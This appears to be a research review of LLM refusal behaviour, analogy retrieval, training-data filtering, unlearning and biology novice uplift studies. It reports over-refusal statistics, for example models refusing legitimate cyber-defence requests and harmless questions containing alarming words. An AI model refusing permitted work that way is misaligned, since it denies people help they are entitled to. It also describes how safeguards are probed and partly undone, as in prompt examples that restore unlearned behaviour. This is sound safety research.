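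This is good evidence that recent models can retrieve distant analogies from what they learned in training, and that they seldom do so by default. It is less clear how often the analogies are useful. Shen and colleagues built and tested only one promising solution for each of four problems, and they acknowledge that some proposals won't work in practice. In a comparison, human judges considered 67% of the solutions from analogies reasonable.

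Language models can also fail to bring up facts they know. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests whether a model can complete an answer when given only its first token. It also cites research in which models failed to produce facts they evidently knew, even after many attempts, and a 2026 finding that recall limits frontier models more than missing knowledge does. If analogies behave like facts in this respect, a model could know all about converging rays and converging armies but not connect them until a prompt suggests the link.

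### Current models and a shared mechanism

The newest relevant test is *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026). An AI agent investigates a simulated system, such as two populations competing for hidden resources, by running experiments and writing equations that predict its behavior. The agent passes only if the equations also predict the system's behavior under conditions the agent never saw. The test covers nine models, including GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

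For part of the test, Ji and colleagues built pairs of systems that share a mechanism, though it acts on different variables and within different equations in each system. They also built a control system that is identical to the second system in the pair but lacks the mechanism. After the agent investigated the first system, a fresh copy of it investigated the others. The copy started with no equations, with the equations the agent had found for the first system, or with that system's true equations.

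| Starting equations | Solved related system | Solved control system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 35 | 1 of 35 |
| The agent's own | 6 of 35 | 0 of 35 |
| The true ones | 10 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

The agent's own equations were correct in only six cases, and in five of those it then solved the related system. Of all 42 agents that had correct equations, 15 solved it, compared with 5 of the 64 without them. The control system shows that having some equations to start from doesn't fully explain this difference.

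So current models can apply a mechanism from one system to another that looks different, though they fail more often than they succeed. But Ji and colleagues gave the agents the equations as a starting hypothesis, which is a strong hint. The test also doesn't show whether the equations misled agents in the control system, where the mechanism was absent, because agents almost never solved that system anyway.

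As of December 2026, no public experiment appears to test whether the newest models notice a distant analogy without any hint. Researchers could easily run one without asking the model what it had used. They could place the radiation story early in a long conversation, ask about the factory much later, and compare the solutions with those of a model that never saw the story.

### Who has to notice

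If a user asks only about tumours and doesn't mention the fortress, the model has no analogy to notice, and the research on people's memory is the better guide. If the user mentions both, the experiments suggest that a one-sentence hint would often be enough, though the request is then openly about a fortress.

A model asked only about a harmful target might also bring up a distant analogy. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that models rarely do this unless the user asks for an analogy.

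A developer might ask a model to check whether harmless-looking explanations share their structure with something dangerous. That request is itself a hint to look for an analogy, so the main worry is that the model will see analogies that aren't there. Suppose one explanation in 1,000 does share such a structure (an invented figure). GPT-4 wrongly credited the radiation story in 14 of 15 trials, and at that rate it would flag the dangerous explanation along with about 930 harmless ones.

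Even a precision of 90% in the business experiment would mean many false alarms when real matches are rare. Fitting and unfitting cases were equally common in that experiment, so a model with perfect recall and 90% precision would wrongly credit a story in about 11% of the unfitting cases. At that rate, the 999 harmless explanations would produce about 110 false alarms for every real match.

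## Do refusals respond to topic, wording, intent or harm?

If a model refuses to answer "How did medieval armies destroy fortresses?", the cause could be the topic, the word "destroy", an inference that the user wants to attack a fortress, or a prediction that the answer would help someone attack one. A single refusal is consistent with all four explanations. So is a high refusal rate on a list of forbidden requests, because those requests usually combine an alarming topic with alarming words, a bad purpose and a harmful answer.

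### Telling the triggers apart

To separate the four triggers, an experimenter needs pairs of requests that differ in only one respect. These invented pairs come close:

| Trigger | One request | The other request |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | What colour is the fortress gate? | What colour is the park gate? |
| Wording | How do I kill the ivy on the fortress wall? | How do I remove the ivy on the fortress wall? |
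| Intent | I plan to seize a castle. How did armies cross moats? | I'm writing a school essay. How did armies cross moats? |
| Harm | How well guarded is the east road? | How old is the east road? |

If a model refuses one request in a pair and answers the other, the trigger in that row made the difference, at least for that pair. But triggers can interact. The word "kill" might matter only in a question about fortresses, for example. A full experiment would therefore use every combination, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of request. Some would be odd, such as one from a person who announces a plan to seize the castle and then asks what colour its gate is. The effect of each trigger is a difference between two averages, each taken over eight kinds of request:

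effect of wording = average refusal rate with alarming words − average refusal rate without them

Published studies have mostly varied one or two triggers at a time. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) sets out a design that labels each request for how risky its background sounds and for whether fulfilling it would cause harm. When the labels disagree, a model that relies on the background will refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) crossed harm with wording and reports refusal rates of 100% for harmful requests with either wording, 59% for harmless requests with alarming words, and 8% for harmless requests without them.

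This suggests that harm matters more than wording, and that wording mainly causes over-refusal. However, a refusal rate can't rise above 100%, so the comparison can't show whether wording would matter for less blatantly harmful requests.

### Changing only the intent

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task and field fixed and varies what the person seems to want. Each of its 115 sets contains a benign request, a malicious one and a dual-use one that could be either. In a set about the fortress, the person might ask which roads can carry a large crowd, first for an evacuation plan, then for an attack, and then without giving a reason. Four paraphrases of each dual-use request bring the total to 805 requests.

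GPT-5.4 wrote the sets of requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. The requests cover seven fields of harm, such as fraud and privacy, and six kinds of task, such as explaining and planning. Four computer science students then reviewed the sets and agreed almost unanimously that the three main requests in each set shared a topic and had the intended purposes.

Uppaal and colleagues gave the requests to 20 models and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers for harm and helpfulness. Their main measure, triplet safety, is the share of sets in which a model answers all three main requests safely. Two models that each give three unsafe answers to the nine main requests in three sets have the same average safety, but a model's triplet safety is two out of three if its unsafe answers all fall in one set and zero if there is one in each set. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar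 average safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety.

A second measure multiplies helpfulness (from 0 to 1) by safety (0 or 1), so an unsafe answer scores 0. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56, and the average across models was 0.42. When a model safely answered both the benign request and the dual-use request, whose purpose was unclear, its dual-use answer scored only 0.04 lower for helpfulness.

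The model refused dual-use requests outright in roughly 2% of responses. In about 54%, it turned the request into a safer task and helped with that. In 22% it discussed the original subject only in general terms, and in another 22% it answered directly. The grader judged 58% of the general answers unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct answers. A general answer may leave out the steps but still reveal how something works or where it is weak.

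For the same reason, models had lower triplet safety when asked to explain something than when asked to plan a procedure. This matters for analogy because a reader can apply an explanation of how something works to another subject.

Small changes in wording also affected whether answers were safe. Uppaal and colleagues compared each model's answers to the five versions of each dual-use request. On average, all five answers were safe in 53% of cases, all five were unsafe in 21%, and the five were mixed in 25%.

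Wording may not have caused all of these mixed results. Many of the models generate text partly at random, so their answers to the same request can differ, and the grader can make mistakes. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of an unsafe grade for reasons unrelated to wording, about 23% of the groups of five would be mixed (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). Asking the identical question five times would show how much of the instability comes from wording.

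The grader also seems to have been lenient. In a check of 120 responses, it rated the harm in dual-use answers about 0.7 points lower than people did on a 0-to-3 scale, so the real share of unsafe answers may be higher.

A model that reacted only to topic would treat all three requests in a set alike, and so would a model that reacted only to harm, because the facts about the roads help an attacker whatever purpose the request states. The design can therefore show whether a model takes account of intent, but not whether it reacts to topic or to harm. A model could also achieve perfect triplet safety by refusing everything, so the measure of helpfulness is necessary.

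### When one word is enough

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) provide stronger evidence that wording matters in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They added one irrelevant word to the end of each of 20 harmless requests that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, almost never refused. The words came from a list of those most strongly linked to refusal in that model, mainly sexual terms, slurs and names of violent crimes. These words raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than neutral words did. In a separate test on more sensitive requests, an irrelevant alarming word raised refusal rates in all eight models they studied, by 10 to 49 points.

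When Qwen3.5-4B refused the harmless requests, it nearly always treated the extra word as part of what the person wanted. So the word may have acted partly by changing the apparent topic. If someone asks for a cake recipe and ends with the name of a crime, the topic is no longer obvious. Zhang and colleagues also cite published evidence that refusal can weaken when a request takes an unfamiliar form, which shouldn't happen if refusal depended only on topic or harm.

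Some of this sensitivity probably comes from how developers write refusals for training. A typical refusal opens with a statement such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained four open models on 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 harmful ones, and varied which parts of the refusals they included.

Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of the safe questions in XSTest, which share vocabulary with harmful ones, after training on refusals that contained both a refusal statement and reasons. It answered 71% when the training refusals contained only reasons. The version trained with refusal statements declined to explain how to blow up a balloon and recommended caution when handling balloons, while the other version gave instructions. Both versions complied with 2% of the requests in one harmful set. In another, the version trained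 on reasons alone complied with 6%, compared with 2% for the other version.

Kim and Kim tested whether a refusal statement could become tied to a single word. They used 256 harmful requests containing the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot", and trained five versions of the model. In each version's training data, only the replies to requests with one chosen word, about 51 of them, began with a refusal statement. The other replies gave only a reason. The table shows how many of 50 harmless questions for each word the model answered after training. The last column averages the four versions in which the refusal statements were paired with a different word.

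| Word in the question | No refusal statements | Statements with this word | Statements with another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 83.0% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 82.5% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42.0% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 65.5% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88.5% |

When the statement was attached to a word, the share of harmless questions containing that word that the model answered was about 11 percentage points lower on average (last two columns). The share barely changed when the statement was attached to a different word, except for "money", where it fell from 60% to 42% whichever other word Kim and Kim had chosen. Most of the drop for "money" was therefore not caused by attaching the statement to "money" in particular. The results for individual words are also rather uncertain, because a difference of six points is only three questions.

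Even so, this is good evidence that training can make a word trigger refusals, because the requests and the reasons were the same in every version. A uniform opening seems to encourage a model to rely on superficial cues even when the opening isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the model answered only 44% of the safe XSTest questions. Commercial developers use far more data and more varied training, so the effect may be smaller in their models.

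Over-refusal also affects people doing real work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that students made while defending computer networks in an official competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

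The models also refused more often when students said they had permission (21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% when they didn't). A follow-up with edited requests suggests that the statement itself contributed to the refusals, though students may also have mentioned permission mainly when a request sounded suspicious. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such statements as a sign of deception. If so, the models do respond to signs of intent, but they interpret an honest explanation as a sign of bad intent.

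To find what best predicted refusal, Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs on different features of the requests. They scored each program by how often it rated a randomly chosen refused request as more likely to be refused than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The program that used sensitive terms and statements of permission scored 0.57, as did the one that used the type of task. The one that used a numerical summary of the request's overall meaning scored 0.83. Campbell and colleagues conclude that models respond more to how close a request is in meaning to harmful ones than to particular words.

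That is plausible, but the low score for sensitive terms is weaker evidence than it looks. The refusal rates imply that only about 5% of the requests contained such terms, so these terms could explain few of the refusals even if they had a strong effect. The summary of overall meaning reflects both the subject and the vocabulary of a request, so its high score doesn't show which of them mattered.

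### Unjust rules

A request can also belong to a suspicious category even when its purpose is good and answering it would do little harm. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied requests for help getting around rules that don't deserve obedience, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families or a workplace rule that the employer changed retroactively. A language model wrote the 1,290 cases, and automated checks removed those in which a reasonable person might defend the rule. Control cases involved fair rules, which a model should not help people break.

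Pattison and colleagues tested 18 configurations of models from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models gave no usable help in 75.4% of the cases with bad rules. These refusals include sympathetic replies that, for example, recommended a formal complaint but didn't help with the request.

Some of these refusals might have been caused by the dangerous knowledge that getting round a bad rule can require, such as how to defeat a security system. The automated checks flagged a need for such knowledge in 57% of the cases. In the remaining cases, the models still refused 59.6% of the time, but they helped 33 percentage points more often when the rule was bad than when it was good. In the flagged cases, the difference was only nine points.

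"Blind" is therefore slightly too strong, but no model distinguished well between bad rules and fair ones. Grok 4 helped people break bad rules most often, in 58% of cases, but it also helped them break fair rules in 33.5% of cases. The GPT-5.4 models helped people break bad rules in no more than 11% of cases.

The models often discussed whether a rule deserved obedience and then refused anyway. GPT-5.4, which graded the replies, found such a discussion in 56.5% of the refusals. Human reviewers thought that GPT-5.4 counted too many, so the real figure is probably lower. But if it is even half that, many models can reason about whether a rule is fair without the conclusion changing what they do.

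One defense of these refusals is that models can't check a user's story. A tenant who wants to break a reasonable lease can describe the landlord as a tyrant. If false stories are common, refusing most such requests may be sensible, and a model that does so isn't necessarily ignoring the difference between just and unjust rules. This defense is reasonable for requests that could hurt someone else, but less persuasive when the only likely harm from a false story is that someone breaks a petty rule.

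These refusals fit a topic-based account only if "topic" includes kinds of action, such as breaking a rule, as well as subjects such as housing. The cases involve authorities ranging from national governments to clubs and landlords, and refusal rates were above 60% in most combinations of authority and type of bad rule.

### Topic and reason inside a model

Two studies of models' internal representations suggest that refusal is more than topic matching. They use the same basic method. Researchers collect requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should answer, and record the model's internal representation of each just before it replies. They then subtract one average from the other:

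refusal direction = average for requests to refuse − average for requests to answer

The result is a list of numbers, called a direction, that describes how the model's internal state differs between the two groups. Researchers can calculate a direction for each kind of refusal and compare these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical ones and 0 for unrelated ones.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three small open models. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes, while others covered requests that were too vague or that the model could not carry out. In Gemma-2-9B, the model they examined most closely, the similarity between the directions for different categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the categories overlapped but were clearly distinct.

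To check whether subject matter could explain this result, Joad and colleagues labelled the subject of every request without regard to its category. Politics and law appeared in all 11 categories, and technology and health each appeared in ten, so subject alone couldn't explain the result.

Joad and colleagues also rewrote requests to keep the subject but change the likely reason for refusing. In the fortress example, a model might refuse "How can I capture the fortress?" on grounds of safety, and "Go and capture the fortress for me" because it has no body. They calculated new directions from the rewritten requests and used each to push Gemma-2-9B towards refusing 50 harmful requests. With the direction for inability, the number of refusals that cited inability rose from 6 to 26.

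Three rewrites towards safety had smaller effects, raising refusals on safety grounds from 26 to between 30 and 33. Two other rewrites had no measurable effect. So topic and the reason for refusing are partly separable in this model.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for topic more tightly in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote groups of four requests with the same topic and format, such as requests for a phone number. One asks about something that doesn't exist, so the model should say it doesn't know. Another asks about a sensitive target, so the model should refuse for safety. Each of these has a nearly identical partner that the model should answer.

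In six small models, the directions for refusing out of ignorance and refusing for safety had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. These models therefore process both kinds of refusal in much the same way. The two directions separate sharply only in the last layers, where the safety direction favours words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues propose that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

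Son and colleagues trained a simple program to tell safety refusals from their harmless counterparts, and it also recognised refusals for ignorance with 80% to 86% accuracy. One trained on refusals for ignorance recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest that safety refusals rely more on the component that the two kinds share.

In one selection step, the researchers started with 269 groups of four requests and kept the 213 (79%) in which all six models refused both of the requests they should refuse and answered both of the others. In most groups, then, a small edit that kept the topic the same switched every model between refusing and answering. A model that refused purely by topic could not do this. However, earlier checks had already removed less suitable requests, so the models would probably do worse on an ordinary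 sample.

A shared component is much better evidence of what happens once a model refuses than of what triggers the refusal. Different triggers could activate the same component, just as a house's doors, windows and smoke detector can all set off one alarm bell.

### Refusal as a special case

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn fixed refusals as a narrow special case, separate from the rest of what they learn about language. An ordinary answer depends on the question, but a fixed refusal is the same for thousands of different requests, so the model only has to learn when to produce it. Any cue that picks out the harmful training examples, including a topic or a word, seems to be enough for that.

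The models' replies to harmful requests began in less varied ways than their replies to ordinary requests. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of replies to ordinary requests. For harmful requests, the most common opening accounted for over 20% of replies from Qwen2.5-7B and about half of those from Llama-3-8B.

They then trained models to respond to harmful requests in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, or a safe reply written for that request. The models learned both fixed texts almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, and also produced them for harmful requests that weren't in the training data. The models never reproduced the individually written replies as exactly.

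Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues also measured how strongly each kind of reply pushed on the model's parameters at the start of training. The push was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary string and 7.3 for a reply suited to the request. By this measure, learning a fixed refusal is much more like memorising an arbitrary string than learning to answer a question. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, since the replies also differed in length and in how natural they were for the model.

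If the argument is right, models should also lose fixed refusals more easily than individual replies when developers continue to train them on harmless material. The evidence is mixed. After such training, the share of harmful answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 42% to 80% if it had learned fixed refusals, and from 35% to 61% if it had learned individual replies. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 49% to 75% with fixed refusals and from 29% to 59% with individual replies. Both models ended up safer with individual replies, but Qwen2.5-7B's share of harmful answers rose slightly more with them. The Qwen2.5-7B result suggests that fixed refusals were less effective to begin with, not that they were easier to lose.

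There is also some tension with the balloon experiment. Kim and Kim greatly reduced over-refusal by training on reasons alone, but Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found about as much over-refusal with individual replies as with fixed ones. Kim and Kim had removed every refusal statement, which may explain the difference.

The special-case argument may apply less to recent commercial models, because the evidence for it comes from small open models released in 2024 or earlier. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 16 models, including several leading commercial ones, responded to 200 harmful requests. Most models explained their refusals by citing the harm or wrongness of the act rather than company policy or a lack of ability.

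These explanations are not good evidence of what triggered a refusal, though. If Son and colleagues are right that models commit to refusing before they specify the reason, a model could refuse because of an alarming word and then produce a sensible ethical argument.

### Is "topic-based" a fair description?

"Topic-based" describes some refusals well but is too simple as a general account. It best fits Pattison and colleagues' results, where most models treated requests to break rules much alike, even when the rule was indefensible. It applies poorly to the matched requests about phone numbers, and to dual-use requests, which models now rarely refuse outright.

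Models probably refuse requests that resemble the ones they learned to refuse. Subject, wording, apparent purpose and likely harm all contribute to the resemblance, and their importance varies from model to model. The strongest evidence that superficial features trigger refusals comes from small or older models. The leading models in these studies were available by April 2026, so the relative importance of these factors may be different in newer ones.

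Which of these triggers is strongest matters less for the concern about analogy. An explanation of how converging rays destroy a tumour has a medical topic, medical vocabulary and a good purpose, and it does no direct harm. A model that refused by wording or intent would give it as readily as one that refused by topic. To refuse it, the model would have to consider what a reader could do with the explanation in a different field.

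None of these experiments tests that ability, because none includes a harmless explanation with the same causal structure as a harmful one. Uppaal and colleagues' results are not encouraging, because their models often revealed too much when explaining how something worked, even though the topic itself signalled possible harm.

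## Can withheld knowledge be rebuilt from harmless knowledge?

Refusal training changes which questions a model answers but usually leaves its knowledge in place. A model that refuses questions about sieges may still contain a great deal of information about them. A developer who wants more protection could delete texts about sieges from the training data or try to remove the information from a trained model.

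Someone may be able to infer withheld facts from harmless ones. Suppose no book gives the location of a fortress, but hundreds of villagers have each written down how far they live from it. Anyone with a map and enough of these accounts can work out where it is. A model might make this kind of inference during training and learn something its developers thought they had removed. Or a user might combine the model's harmless answers with facts from elsewhere to infer what was withheld.

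### A city that no document names

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could make this kind of inference. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 further training on roughly 25,000 statements about five mystery places. Each statement gave the distance or direction between one of these places and a well-known city. One of the places, "City 50337", was Paris, but no statement identified it. To prevent easy guesses, the researchers used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added small errors to the distances.

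A single distance puts Paris somewhere on a huge circle around Sydney, for example. A distance from a second city narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third is usually enough to tell which is right. The statements therefore determine the answer together, although each contains very little information alone. When asked to name the mystery cities, the trained models were right 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred to answer questions about food, which the training statements never mentioned. Given a choice between a typical local food and foods from neighbouring countries, they put 57% of their probability on the local one.

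The models did all this without writing out any reasoning. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead of in its training data, so the trained models probably worked out the cities during training rather than when they read the question. A developer would find this hard to monitor, because no text records the inference.

In another task, models learned from individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could still tell from the probabilities a GPT-3.5 model gave which of the two coins it had trained on.

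These conditions favoured the models, which saw thousands of similar statements about each place, whereas ordinary training text might contain a few clues among millions of irrelevant documents. The models also did poorly on a harder task, in which they had to identify two unlabelled arithmetic rules from the rules' outputs. Treutlein and colleagues therefore thought models of the time were unlikely to manage such inferences where safety was at stake. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, so their conclusion may not hold for models two years newer.

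Later research has mostly extended the finding to other artificial settings. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines how models use facts from earlier in training to interpret later examples, and cites evidence that a model can describe a behaviour after training only on instances of it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a more practical test in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). It gives coding agents limited information about published biological tools and measures whether they can recreate them. Some developers withhold details of such tools partly to prevent misuse, and AISI expects agents to get better at working around the omissions. As of December 2026, no public experiment appears to have removed a real subject from a leading model's training data and measured how much of it the model could infer.

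### Leaving a subject out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed a real subject, but from small models. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with one part of biology filtered out. They measured what was missing with questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones.

Their filter can work in two stages:

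1. **A word search.** A program looks for terms on a list and flags documents that contain at least two. About 92% of documents pass at this point.
2. **A classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads each flagged document and judges whether it really concerns the unwanted subject or only shares some of its vocabulary.

The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every flagged document. Even with both stages, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training used.

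It was hard to measure what the filtered models didn't know, because some questions on the standard test can be answered without the relevant knowledge. Each question has four possible answers, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest would score 46%. They therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a second version in which the model judged each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance, while their general knowledge and common sense hardly changed.

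The missing knowledge was also difficult to restore. The filtered models were substantially resistant to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, whereas a few hundred steps usually undo safeguards that developers add after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not change their knowledge of the subject.

However, filtered models could still use the removed information when it was supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer given the summary of a particular research paper, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included that summary. A model with web search might therefore recover much of what a filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues add that this would give users limited extra help, since a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model.

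Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies such as rudeness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from only a few documents, while a model can pick up a tendency from almost anywhere. A general principle may be more like a tendency. The idea that weak forces can converge on a target appears in medicine, optics and firefighting, so deleting every book about sieges would leave it in the training data. The experiment tested only specific facts, so applying its results to general principles is an inference.

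### Do harmless parts add up to something harmful?

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that removing dangerous facts may not remove a dangerous capability. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which depend on combining many pieces of knowledge, perhaps from several fields. A model that has lost the dangerous pieces might rebuild the capability from the harmless ones it kept. A test of whether the model can recall the deleted facts would not detect this.

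This is an argument, not an experimental result, and the filtering experiment is evidence against its strongest form. The filtered models were trained on hundreds of billions of words of other text, yet they scored no better than chance on the questions. If harmless knowledge easily filled such gaps, they should have done better.

A weaker form of the argument could still be true, since a large model that can think for an hour might do much better than the models tested. Those models were small, weren't trained to follow instructions and answered without first reasoning in writing, so they had little opportunity to work anything out. The questions tested factual knowledge, while Barez and colleagues are mainly worried about abilities. The strictest filter also discarded over 8% of all documents, which probably included plenty of harmless material that a model could have reasoned from.

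Whether a model can rebuild a withheld fact probably depends on whether the remaining facts determine it. Distances to enough other cities determine the position of Paris, so deleting its name achieves little. But the number of soldiers who can safely cross a mined road has to be measured, because nothing in a textbook on tumours determines it. If this is right, filtering should work best for measurements and historical details, and worst for conclusions that follow from widely known principles.

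O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on deliberately false documents about the removed subject, expecting this to make the truth even harder to recover. Instead, it often raised the filtered models' test scores. False documents shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the models became familiar enough with the subject to guess better. This is plausible, and if it is right, a high score may reflect good guessing rather than knowledge, even on a carefully designed test.

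### Unlearning when the knowledge overlaps

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many researchers study unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Unlearning works best for isolated facts, such as details about one person, and is harder for dual-use subjects. Ronchetti (2026) explains in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* that harmful and harmless requests share vocabulary and methods, and that a model represents them similarly in its earlier layers. Changing the model's parameters to damage the harmful knowledge therefore tends to damage the harmless knowledge too.

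Ronchetti's solution is to find out which directions the harmless knowledge uses and leave those alone. He runs matched harmless requests through the model and records its internal representations. He then finds a small set of directions, V, that captures 95% of their variation. In the layers he edits, this takes only about 8% of the available dimensions. An edit ΔW then affects a representation h only through the part that lies outside those directions:

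effect of the edit = ΔW(I − VVᵀ)h

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, and VVᵀh is the part of h that lies along the harmless directions. In an invented example, suppose h has two numbers instead of thousands, every harmless request has the form (1, 0), and a harmful one is (0.8, 0.6). The formula sets the first number to zero. This leaves nothing of the harmless request, so the edit has no effect on it, but leaves (0, 0.6) of the harmful one for the edit to act on.

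The results on four small models were mixed. Qwen3.5-4B's rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, with no loss of accuracy on the matched harmless requests. Gemma-3-4B's rate fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. A quicker version of the method caused hardly any forgetting in Gemma, lowering its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 41.1% to 39.1%.

Harmless material in the prompt also restored some of the behaviour. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-4B complied with 1.5% of harmful requests after unlearning, but with 15.8% when the prompt also contained a legitimate scientific example. That was less than half the 37.4% that Ronchetti measured with such examples before unlearning. The examples may have helped the model rebuild what it had lost, as Barez and colleagues would predict, or they may simply have primed it to answer. The experiment doesn't separate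 these explanations.

The more important limit for analogies is that, under the formula, the edit can't affect a request that lies entirely along the harmless directions. A question about treating a tumour with converging rays would presumably be such a request, so a developer who used this method to remove knowledge of sieges would leave the medical explanation intact. The method is meant to preserve harmless knowledge like this, and any reader who can transfer the principle from medicine to sieges can still do so.

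### How much would it help a person?

Recovering knowledge makes someone more dangerous only if a lack of knowledge was holding them back. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recounts that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Two studies published in February 2026 tested whether people with little biology experience could make use of such models.

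Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four test sets that had expert scores, novices with models did better than experts without them. The study was small, with groups of 10 and 47 people. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices seem to have lowered their scores.

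Laboratory work gave different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks. They knew the goals but received no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The judges did not know who had used models.

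| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the task of growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The main result is uncertain because it rests on five successes in one group and four in the other. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

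After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility of no benefit. Participants with models also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These models therefore seem likely to provide a modest benefit but unlikely to provide a very large one.

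Some features of the trial would have exaggerated the help available to a real wrongdoer. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers, participants could ask directly about what they were doing, and the laboratory was already equipped. Someone with only harmless explanations from another field would presumably gain less than these participants did, though nobody has tested this.

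### Was it the hands or the advice?

Laboratory skill is hard to learn from text, which may partly explain the weak result. Consistent with this, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But a similar gap appears in medical advice, which requires no manual skill. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of test cases, while members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group. People may leave out important details or fail to recognise the right answer among several.

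The models in the laboratory trial were also often wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that researchers at SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked closely at one task that began with choosing materials, which a person could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made poor manual skills look like the main obstacle.

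However, many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Among those 29, the success rate at the hands-on part was 41%. That may be a little high, since people who chose correctly were probably more careful in general. But it suggests that bad advice accounted for much of the failure.

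A trial of mid-2025 models can't settle the matter for later ones, mainly because better models can give better advice, even if they don't improve anyone's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. No public trial appears to have repeated the experiment with these models yet.

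Progress since then may not have removed the practical obstacles, though. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) rates the model as highly capable on biology tests but finds no distinct jump from its predecessors.

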